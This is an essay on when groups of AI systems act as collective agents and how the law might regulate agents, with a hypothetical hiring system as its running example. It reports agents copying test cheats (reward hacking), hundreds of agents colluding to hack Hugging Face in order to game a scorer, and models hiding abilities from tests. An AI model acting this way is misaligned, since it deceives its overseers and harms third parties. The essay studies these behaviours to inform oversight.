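The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in 2011 that a group of people is an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that on this account the members need not share any beliefs or desires.

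A company fits the account well. Its financial records and sales reports represent the world, the strategy its board adopted motivates it, and its procedures turn the two into decisions. Employees help carry out the strategy even if they dislike it or have never read it.

A company can reach a decision that most of its directors oppose. Suppose three directors are considering a new warehouse, which the company should open only if demand is growing and the site is safe.

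| Director | Is demand growing? | Is the site safe? | Should the company open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions separately and acts on the answers, the company opens the warehouse, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The decision follows from the company's own recorded views.

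The hiring system that sends e-mail has rough equivalents of all three features: its memory, the employer's instruction and the loop. The 300 systems with a shared database have common records but no common instruction. They may still have a common goal, since a group might pursue one that nobody wrote down. Finding such a goal requires a test based on behaviour.

### A test for collective agents

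Jørgensen and colleagues extend the behavioural tests for single systems to groups. In simplified form, their method has four steps:

1. Describe the group in detail, including who decides what, what each member aims at, and how the decisions affect the outcome.
2. Write a simpler description in which one decision-maker pursues one goal, and state which parts of the group each element stands for.
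3. Change something in the group, such as what an action leads to, and make the matching change in the simple description.
4. Compare the results. If the simple description gives the right probabilities after every such change, the group is a *collective agent* with that goal.

An inspector could test the 300 hiring systems by correcting the applicant's entry in the database. If the systems were only copying one another's rejections, the applicant would start to get interviews. If the group had the goal of keeping her out, the systems would find other reasons to reject her.

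The definition has a loophole, because anything counts as an agent if its goal ranks all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy changes in at least some circumstances.

The main example is the actor-critic algorithm, a common design for systems that learn by trial and error. An actor chooses the action that a critic scores highest, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the reward that actually follows. The actor therefore aims for high predicted reward and the critic for accurate predictions, but neither aims for actual reward.

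Suppose a builder uses this design to choose between a plain and a friendly wording for interview invitations, and the reward is a booked interview. Applicants open 30% of the plain messages and 70% of the friendly ones. Of those who open the message, 80% book an interview, and 20% of those who don't open it book through the website.

chance of a booking = 0.8 × share who open + 0.2 × share who don't

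This gives 38% for the plain wording and 62% for the friendly one. An accurate critic produces these scores, so the actor chooses the friendly wording. Then the booking link breaks, and only 20% of people who open the message then book an interview. Staff phone everyone who didn't open the message, and 80% of them book. Once the critic learns the new figures, the scores reverse and the actor switches to the plain wording.

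The description "It chooses the wording more likely to produce a booking" predicts both choices without mentioning the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a one-step system like this, the description is right whatever the probabilities are. The pair is therefore a collective agent that seeks actual reward.

Kenton and colleagues had already suggested modelling the pair as one agent, but had not explained why. The explanation matters because analysing the parts separately can miss an incentive. Under a standard method for reading incentives from a diagram, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have a reason to influence whether applicants open their messages, but the pair does. If different suppliers had made the actor and the critic, each could truthfully say that its product had no such aim.

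The proof doesn't cover every change to the system. The simple description contains no critic, so we can't use it to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If a programmer fixed the plain wording's score at 90%, the actor would keep choosing that wording even if nobody booked.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents with the same goal may still not behave as one agent. Suppose two scheduling agents both want to book as many interviews as possible. They book one a day if both use the old calendar, two if both use the new one, and none if they use different calendars. If both start with the old calendar, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new calendar, so describing the pair as a single agent predicts the wrong outcome. The two would form a collective agent if each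 chose a calendar assuming that the other would adapt to its choice.

Whether a group behaves as one agent also depends on how it combines its members' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who had different preferences about pollution. Each country used a voting rule to set its pollution level. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new levels. They trained the model on 1,000 such changes, tested it on 500 others, and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the level from before the change.

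| Voting rule | How a country decides | Model's error | Baseline's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Payments encourage citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

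The 95.0% result is less impressive than it looks, because the single-agent description was bound to fit. Under that rule, adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of exactly the same form as the goal that the model assigns to a country. The result for median voting is more informative because the mathematics didn't guarantee a fit. Under a random dictator, the pollution level depends on which citizen the country happens to pick, so it can't be predicted from a stable goal.

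The simulation is a proof of concept with invented citizens, but it shows that the same members can form something close to a single agent under one rule and not under another. The builder of a hiring system could face a similar choice. Three models scoring each applicant might together behave like one evaluator with stable preferences if the system used the middle score, but probably would not if it picked one model's score at random.

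### When fixed parts cannot form an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, parts with fixed policies cannot together form a non-trivial agent. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does, so a system can respond to a new observation without changing its policy. The rule that rejects anyone with a score below 60 treats applicants differently depending on their scores, but the rule itself would stay the same even if the employer discovered that low scorers made better managers.

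The theorem applies to a simple description that has passed the test if two further conditions hold. Every change in the description must match some possible change in the real group, and the description must keep every distinction among the observations that the group's decision depends on. For example, suppose a fixed rule invites everyone with a forklift licence and nobody else. If the share of applicants with a licence rises from 30% to 60%, the share of applicants invited doubles. The group would seem to have adopted a more generous policy in a description that counted applications but left out licences, although the rule had not changed.

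The theorem is less reassuring about language models than it seems, because they can adapt to what they read even though their parameters stay fixed in use. An inspector can call a model's policy fixed by counting everything it has read as an observation, but the simple description must then keep every distinction in that text, so it is no longer simple. If the inspector instead treats earlier messages as changing the policy, the theorem doesn't apply.

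Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind could help rule out collusion where safety depends on AI systems opposing each other, as when two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. They present the theorem as only a first example. Their models describe behaviour that has already settled, so the models don't show how a group gradually becomes an agent.

### How far copying can go

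Nobody appears to have run the formal test on a large group of language-model agents. Existing evidence can still help distinguish between three explanations of why such a group acts together. The explanations imply different outcomes when the behaviour stops working.

| Explanation | What the members do | If the behaviour stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Each copies what it sees others do | Members continue while they can still see examples |
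| Coordination | Members with goals of their own share information and divide the work | Each member leaves when something else serves its own goal better |
| Collective agent | Their joint behaviour fits a single goal | The group finds another way to reach the goal |

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on imitation. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% still cheated.

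In one experiment, AI agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. In a second experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In a third, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

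Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread from a planted agent.

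This looks like imitation. A group trying to get its work accepted should have given up a method that the reviewer kept rejecting, but a third of the agents continued to use it. The group also didn't preserve the habit. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission, or that the record supplies a method that passes. Either explanation requires only that separate agents respond to what they read.

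Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already labelled as accepted.

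A shared store of work can spread cheating even if the agents never message each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a common library. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The candidate database could spread rejections in the same way if hiring systems treat another employer's rejection as a sound judgement.

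### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more organised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents assigned those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

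Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass without completing their tasks.

Several findings fit a single agent with that goal. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results could help only other agents. The group also developed rules for shared work. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped answering, another agent announced a deadline for objections, waited, and then replaced the missing file, and the original owner later thanked it.

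The group also had something like a company's recorded beliefs, including a false one. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. It did not, so they could have passed by submitting answers they already had. The later work, including the attack, depended on this mistake.

Other findings fit a looser group of agents with similar goals. Many of the agents that took risks for others had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances or had little of their computing budget left. One agent removed its experiment after estimating that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit. Agents also overwrote one another's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step.

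Copying probably played a part too. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Given Vaid's experiments, such high participation is weak evidence of a common goal. One agent judged the activity malicious and took no part, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong.

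*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes what went wrong in two overlapping ways. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. Anderson also reports that OpenAI blames part of the behaviour on training agents to work under another agent's direction. An agent trained this way might accept an assignment from a stranger without sharing the stranger's goal.

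The group clearly gained abilities. Wijk and colleagues believe it reached several milestones that no agent of similar skill could have reached alone, though they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson cites a less favourable result from Anthropic, in which groups of agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents did with the same amount of computation. Whether the group gained a goal of its own is less clear, because many of its members were already trying to cheat the scorer before they found one another.

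The events don't show whether the group acted as one agent. On 6 July, before these agents started, OpenAI replaced the software that earlier agents were using to communicate, which erased their messages. Two days later, new agents had set up another message board. A collective agent would restore a lost channel, but so would separate copies of the same models given the same impossible tasks.

A better test would have been to convince the agents that the scorer didn't check their methods. A group with the single goal of passing would then have submitted its answers and abandoned the attack. If hundreds of agents had continued, the single-goal description would have been wrong.

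On the present evidence, the systems in the incident coordinated, and copying reinforced that coordination. For a few days the group may also have been a weak collective agent with the narrow goal of defeating the scorer. Even the evidence of coordination calls for some caution, because Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the records and warn that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

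### When nobody runs the whole group

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the obvious company for California to sue. OpenAI ran the agents and held the records, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model behind most of the attack as an internal research prototype.

Even so, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The independent investigators later needed about 1,300 full transcripts and roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to reconstruct the events. Nobody could easily do the same for 300 hiring systems, because each employer has only its own logs. Hammond and colleagues warn that measuring a group's behaviour may require information that neither outsiders nor the other developers can get. The formal test is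 therefore hardest to run when no single company is in charge.

The group would also be hard to place under the EU AI Act, because the 300 systems together have no provider or stated purpose. They might count as one system under the European Commission's draft rule on linked systems, but that would not identify anyone who built the whole or could correct it.

Calling the group an agent would not solve this problem, because a person or company has to carry out any duty. The regulator would have to classify the members and the service that connects them. If a hiring system uses other employers' rejections, its builder should have to assess the effect of those rejections, just as it would assess the effect of the parser.

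The database would take part in selection if it flagged people whom many employers had rejected, just as a memory does if it suggests former applicants. Its operator may also be the only company that can see that an applicant has been rejected everywhere, even if it never intended to judge anyone.

A regulator choosing a remedy still needs to know whether the group is a collective agent. If the systems are copying, correcting the record may be enough. If they are coordinating, the regulator may have to cut the channel between them. A collective agent might replace that channel, so the regulator would have to restrict all the members at once. The applicant needs protection in each case, so the duty to investigate her rejections should not depend on which explanation is right.

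The operator could start by correcting her entry and checking whether invitations follow. Deleting the old rejection would probably work better than marking it as withdrawn, since 68% of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Vaid has not yet tested deletion.

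## Rules that do not depend on a single agent-or-tool label

Lawmakers can avoid deciding whether the hiring system is an agent by basing legal duties on something else. A law could grade systems by how autonomously they work, ban systems with particular abilities, limit what a system can access, or make a named person or company responsible for each system.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng and colleagues grade a system by what its user still has to do.

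| Level | User's role | Hiring system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs every action | The recruiter tells the system to read a résumé, then tells it to score that résumé |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | The recruiter and the system build the shortlist together |
| 3 | Consultant: supplies expertise and preferences while the system leads | The system runs the search but checks whether a forklift licence matters more than a degree |
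| 4 | Approver: steps in only at failures, high-risk moments or points chosen in advance | The system sends invitations but needs approval for each rejection |
| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and press an emergency off switch | The system sends everything itself |

The version that sends e-mail is clearly at level 5. The version that writes a list is harder to place because it ranks 200 people without consulting anyone, which suggests a high level, but nothing happens to them until the recruiter acts, which suggests a low one. Feng's scale measures who leads the work, which can differ from who makes the final decision.

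Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. It adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. A law could do the same, for example by requiring logs at every level, a test of the recruiter's attention at level 4, and a cap on rejections per hour at level 5.

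Such a law would have to specify which scale it uses, because the published scales differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one that describes the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while Feng's scale gives the user those two roles in the reverse order. Another scale counts tasks, so a system that can do one automated task has "restricted autonomy", the lowest grade shown, even if that task is rejecting 150 people. The comparison also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although Feng and colleagues list two research systems at their top level, where the user can only read the logs and switch the system off.

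In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed describing a system with a profile instead of a single level. The profile has four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and the range of tasks it can do. Switching on e-mail raises the hiring system's autonomy and efficacy but barely changes the other two. A legislature could use the profile to match duties to dangers, with approval rules for high efficacy and open-ended testing for complex goals. But it would have to set a threshold on each dimension, and companies could dispute all four.

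Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed tiers of regulation based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. A system weak in all three would face no special requirements, and one strong in only one would face light requirements that depend on its use. A system strong in two would need registration, outside audits and a documented argument that it is safe. A system strong in all three would need approval before training. Aguirre would forbid any system above certain limits on computing power until governments agreed to raise the limits. He wants companies to build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties.

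The hiring system's tier depends on whether an inspector counts only what the product does or everything the model inside it can do. The product does one job, so the version that sends e-mail is strong in autonomy and perhaps intelligence, but not in generality. The model can also write software and explain tax law. If the inspector counts all the model's abilities, the version that writes a list is already strong in intelligence and generality, and the version that sends e-mail is strong in all three dimensions. The heaviest duties would then apply to a product that fills warehouse jobs. If the inspector counts only what the product does, a company could avoid those duties by selling an intelligent, general model and a separate autonomous loop, and letting customers combine them.

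Companies can also move a system down a level without making it safer. Adding an approval screen takes the hiring system from level 5 to level 4, even if the recruiter approves everything. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question at level 4.

### The border between driver assistance and automated driving

Car makers have worked with a legal border like this for years. The engineering body SAE International divides driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel can look away but must take over when the car signals.

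Legal responsibility can change at this boundary. German law has let drivers of level 3 cars turn their attention away from traffic since 2017. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives itself and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. California requires permits for autonomous vehicles, but not for driver assistance that needs constant supervision.

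There is some evidence that carmakers keep their systems just below level 3. In late 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was a level 2 system and that it expected this to remain so on general release. The state's rules for autonomous vehicles therefore didn't apply, although Tesla was selling the feature as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving". Mercedes-Benz, one of the few companies to sell a level 3 car, left its level 3 feature out of the revised S-Class in early 2026 and promoted a more capable level 2 system.

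These cases don't prove that the law kept either company at level 2. Level 3 is harder to build, because the car has to keep driving safely until a distracted person is ready to take over, and few customers had paid for the Mercedes version. But a level 2 system can offer much of the same convenience while the driver remains responsible for watching the road, so makers have a legal reason as well as an engineering one to choose level 2.

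US authorities have dealt with the problem partly by imposing duties on makers of driver-assistance systems, which fall below the threshold for automated vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required crash reports for level 2 systems as well as automated vehicles since 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver had looked away while using Autopilot.

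Just as a car can use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, an employer with the hiring system can use fictitious applicants to check whether a recruiter is reading the résumés. If a regulator required that check at every level, builders would have much less reason to stay at level 4.

### A ban on systems with listed traits

A list of forbidden traits covers systems based on what they can do, whether or not anyone supervises them. The main example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or a system that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

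An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader in one respect, because it covered systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. The provision on modification matters for composed systems because new orchestration code can greatly improve a model's performance. Without it, a developer could sell a model that falls just short of the threshold and leave customers to add the remaining code.

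The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the figure above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

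The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this is the part most relevant to ordinary systems. It defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the first as an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, even inside a company.

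Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason also points out that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI that designs and builds better AI) and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

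Other evidence supports the first objection. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A prosecutor could easily describe that as automating research. But the bill does not specify whether automating a quarter of the work counts as automating "the process", so lawyers could still dispute it.

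A more exact threshold would help, but people could still disagree about whether it had been met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. Overall progress in AI abilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly be the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, read her colleagues' investigation of the company and concluded that it had already met it. Under a criminal law, a disagreement like this could determine whether someone went to prison.

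The sponsors do not appear to have answered this criticism directly. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That assurance limits the pause, but not the separate ban on precursor traits. The sponsors may also have intended to cover current models, since they cited those models' abilities as reasons to act. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill.

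Some who share the sponsors' concern also want a narrower approach. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

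The bill would treat both versions of the hiring system the same way. If the model inside can automate AI research, the employer might be breaking the law by possessing it, even if it only uses the model to rank warehouse managers. If the model has none of the six traits, the employer can use the system to reject thousands of people without breaking this law. The hiring system could also acquire a trait for harmless reasons. If it updated its own instructions after each round of interviews, someone could say that it modified its own functions. Almost any model that can write e-mails is also able to write deceptive ones.

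A company could try to avoid the ban by spreading a forbidden ability across several products. One model might propose experiments, another might write the code, and ordinary software might return the results to the first. Together they could automate AI research, even if none would do so alone. An inspector would have to test the products in combination, just as developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice test models inside larger systems. Because the ban covers systems that "display" a trait, a developer might also train a model to conceal an ability during tests.

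Despite these problems, listing a system's traits works better for some dangers than grading its autonomy. A system that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous even if it only answers questions, because a person can carry out the plan. Correctly classifying it as a tool would not protect anyone.

### Rules about what a system can reach

A law could also control the connections and permissions through which a system acts. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises rules built around separate models or systems, which points towards this approach. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt also argue that regulators who check only intermittently lack the means to supervise agents or intervene in their actions. A regulator following this reasoning would check which services an agent can currently reach, and keep checking as they change.

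Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework along these lines in January 2026. It is voluntary, so its recommendations are not legal requirements, though existing laws still apply to companies that use agents. The framework has four parts:

1. *Assess and limit the risks in advance.* Before choosing a task for an agent, a company should consider whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It should then give the agent only the access it needs.
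2. *Make people meaningfully accountable.* The company should divide responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action. It should also check that the approval still works in practice.
3. *Use technical controls.* The company should test the agent's whole workflow, introduce it gradually and monitor it in use.
4. *Prepare the users.* People who work with the agent should know what it can do, what data it can reach and when to step in.

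The framework would treat the two versions of the hiring system differently. The version that writes a list needs to read résumés and old applications but doesn't need to send anything. The version that sends e-mail can contact people outside the company and can't take a message back. Its builder might let it send invitations freely, require approval for rejections, and restrict it to services the builder has assessed, so that it could no longer call a background-check service it happened to find.

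This design improves on a label because it applies to the setting that the builder changed. Nobody has to decide whether the whole system became an agent when the builder switched on the e-mail permission. An inspector can read the permission in the configuration, and the orchestration code can enforce it on every run, whatever the model writes.

Permission rules are much less effective for advice. The list-writing system cannot reject anybody, but the 180 applicants below the recruiter's cut-off still lose their chance. Permission rules also miss unfair patterns in permitted messages, such as rejections of people who have taken medical leave. The rules also have to cover combinations of permissions, such as reading and sending, as well as individual connections.

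A company could avoid permission rules by running the agent through the recruiter's own account. The hiring system would then use the recruiter's browser, mailbox and database, much as Perplexity's shopping assistant worked through its user's browser. Although the software would formally have no permissions of its own, it would have all of the recruiter's, including access to salary records unrelated to hiring. A rule against this would have to require separate credentials for the agent, even when it works on a person's behalf.

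Access is also different from legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can limit what an agent reaches without settling the authority under which it acts. For example, the hiring system can send a job offer because it has permission to send e-mail, but someone still has to decide whether it may make offers, on what terms, and who is bound if it makes a bad one.

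### A person or company that answers for the agent

The fourth design requires that someone be identifiable as responsible for the agent, without restricting what the agent can do. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed requiring autonomous agents to register and carry identification. Companies already register before they do business, and courts and customers use those records to identify them. An agent that makes contracts or sends rejections can affect strangers in similar ways, but those strangers may have no way to trace it.

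Alan Chan, who led the work on the four traits of agency, has developed the technical side with colleagues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring while the agent runs, and logs of what it did. *IDs for AI Systems*, from the same year, proposes giving each running instance of a system an identifier that could link to information about its components, certification and past incidents.

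If this were applied to the hiring system, each rejection would carry an identifier that leads to the employer and the builder. The applicant with the gap in her employment could find out which company to contact, and a regulator could search for other complaints about the same system. The version that writes a list could also be in the register, but its output never leaves the employer, so the recruiter's own e-mail would have no identifier unless the law also required one when software had ranked the applicant.

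Blycha and colleagues would go further than identification, proposing a registry in which every AI system has a record tied to one or more legal persons. Lawyers would write machine-readable terms for the system, and other software would check each action against those terms as it happened. For the hiring system, the terms might allow invitations but not job offers, and require human review before a rejection. If the employer or a regulator withdrew the system's authority, the checking software would block its next action.

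The proposal is an architecture, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. Terms that call for judgement would be the hardest to write. Software can detect a missing approval more easily than it can determine whether a ranking criterion is necessary for the job. A court might also disagree with the software's answer after an applicant has lost the job.

Registration also wouldn't prevent mistakes such as a parser misreading a two-column résumé, and the register wouldn't show whether the builder or the parser's supplier was to blame. It would at least give the applicant someone to sue first, who could then seek a contribution from the others. The law would have to require the registered party to have insurance or enough money to pay, because otherwise the builder could register the system through a subsidiary that owns nothing.

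Some agents will never appear in a register. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already use agents that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge. They suggest that organisations admit only registered agents to their systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to register their agents. A job site could refuse requests from an unidentified hiring system, for example. But a system that uses the recruiter's login looks like the recruiter to the site, and Perplexity declined to label its assistant's requests even when Amazon wanted it to. A law would have to penalise false or missing identification, and even then a website might not detect the violation.

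### How many agents there are

A registry also needs a rule for counting agents. Suppose one builder sells the hiring system to 300 employers, and every employer's system uses the same model. The builder starts a fresh copy of the orchestration code for every applicant, and each employer's copies share one memory. If each employer has 200 applicants, an official could count one agent by model, 300 by memory, or 60,000 by copy of the code.

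In *How to Count AIs*, a forthcoming law review article, Yonathan Arbel and two colleagues point out that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, so the law can't rely on physical bodies to tell them apart. They use *thin* identification to mean connecting every action to a human or company that is accountable for it. *Thick* identification means picking out a lasting unit with reasonably stable goals, so that the law can respond to that unit's own conduct over time.

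Thin identification is enough for most claims against the hiring system. The rejected applicant needs to know only that the message came from this employer's use of this builder's product. She doesn't need to know which copy wrote it, because any copy with the same faulty parser would have made the same mistake.

The number of agents matters more when a rule applies to each one. If the law allows 20 automated rejections an hour per agent, a builder can send 200 an hour by running ten copies. If a regulator suspends a registered agent, the builder can register a new one with the same model, instructions and memory. These rules would work better if they applied to the employer or the product. A cap could cover all rejections for one job, and a suspension could cover every system that uses the faulty combination of parser and ranking function.

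For cases that need thick identification, Arbel and colleagues suggest the "algorithmic corporation", a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, so a claimant wouldn't have to work out which copy of a system had acted. The AI systems running it would have a reason to guard access to its money and computing power, because a badly behaved new system could waste both. The scheme assumes that AI systems respond to such incentives, which the behavioural tests haven't established for most of them. It would probably make matters worse for the hiring system, since the employer and the builder already exist and a new company between them might only shield both from liability.

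When systems share parts, a single owner is hard to identify, but a law can make different parties responsible for different things. The employer could answer to applicants, the builder for the combined system, and the model developer for faults in the model. If 300 separately built systems share one database, its operator could have a duty to correct false entries. Blycha and colleagues define an agent to include both copies that an agent makes of itself and systems of several agents acting together. A register based on this definition could list a group as well as its members, though someone would still have to be responsible for the group's entry.

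### The case for keeping the simple label

The table compares the four designs with a plain rule that gives agents heavy duties and tools light ones.

| Rule | Version that writes a list | Version that sends e-mail | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple label | Light duties | Heavy duties | Lists that recruiters follow without checking | Add an approval screen that nobody uses properly |
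| Graded autonomy | A disputed level | The highest level | Serious harm from systems with low grades | Stay one level below the heavier duties |
| Forbidden traits | Banned only if it has a listed trait | The same | Ordinary mistakes, such as a misread résumé | Spread the trait across several parts |
| Permissions | Access to read, but not to send | Limits on messages and approval for rejections | Harm through advice, and unfair patterns in permitted actions | Run the agent through a recruiter's account |
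| Named party | A registered owner whom applicants may never find | An owner whom applicants can trace from the e-mail | The mistake itself, and who among the suppliers caused it | Name a company with no money, or leave the agent unregistered |

The simple label is the easiest of these rules to apply. An inspector can submit a fictitious application on a Sunday, when no recruiter is working, and see whether a rejection arrives. The inspector doesn't need to choose a scale, measure the model's intelligence or map every connection. A small employer could run the same check without a lawyer or an engineer.

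The label also gives companies clear notice. Before it sells the hiring system, the builder knows whether the e-mail setting is on and that switching it on will bring heavier duties. Under the precursor rule, it would have to predict whether a court would think some ability "could lead to" superintelligence. A company can plan for a strict rule more easily than for a vague one, and clear notice matters most in criminal law.

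The label's third advantage is that it gives companies a reason to build tools instead of agents. Suppose the duties for agents would cost the builder €200,000 a year. It would leave out automatic e-mail unless customers would pay more than that for it. If advising is safer than acting when a person really checks the advice, the rule would encourage safer products without telling engineers how to build them. A five-level system gives a weaker incentive at each step, and a trait list gives a company no reason to prefer one version of the hiring system over the other.

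The same incentive can lead a builder to pass off an agent as a tool. For €5,000 the builder could add a button labelled "approve", avoid the €200,000 in duties, and leave the system's behaviour almost unchanged. Level 2 driving suggests that companies will notice this opportunity. A legislature could limit it by treating any system connected to an e-mail or payment service as an agent, unless its builder shows that people catch most of the planted mistakes. The rule would then cost more to apply, but the companies that want the lighter duties would pay.

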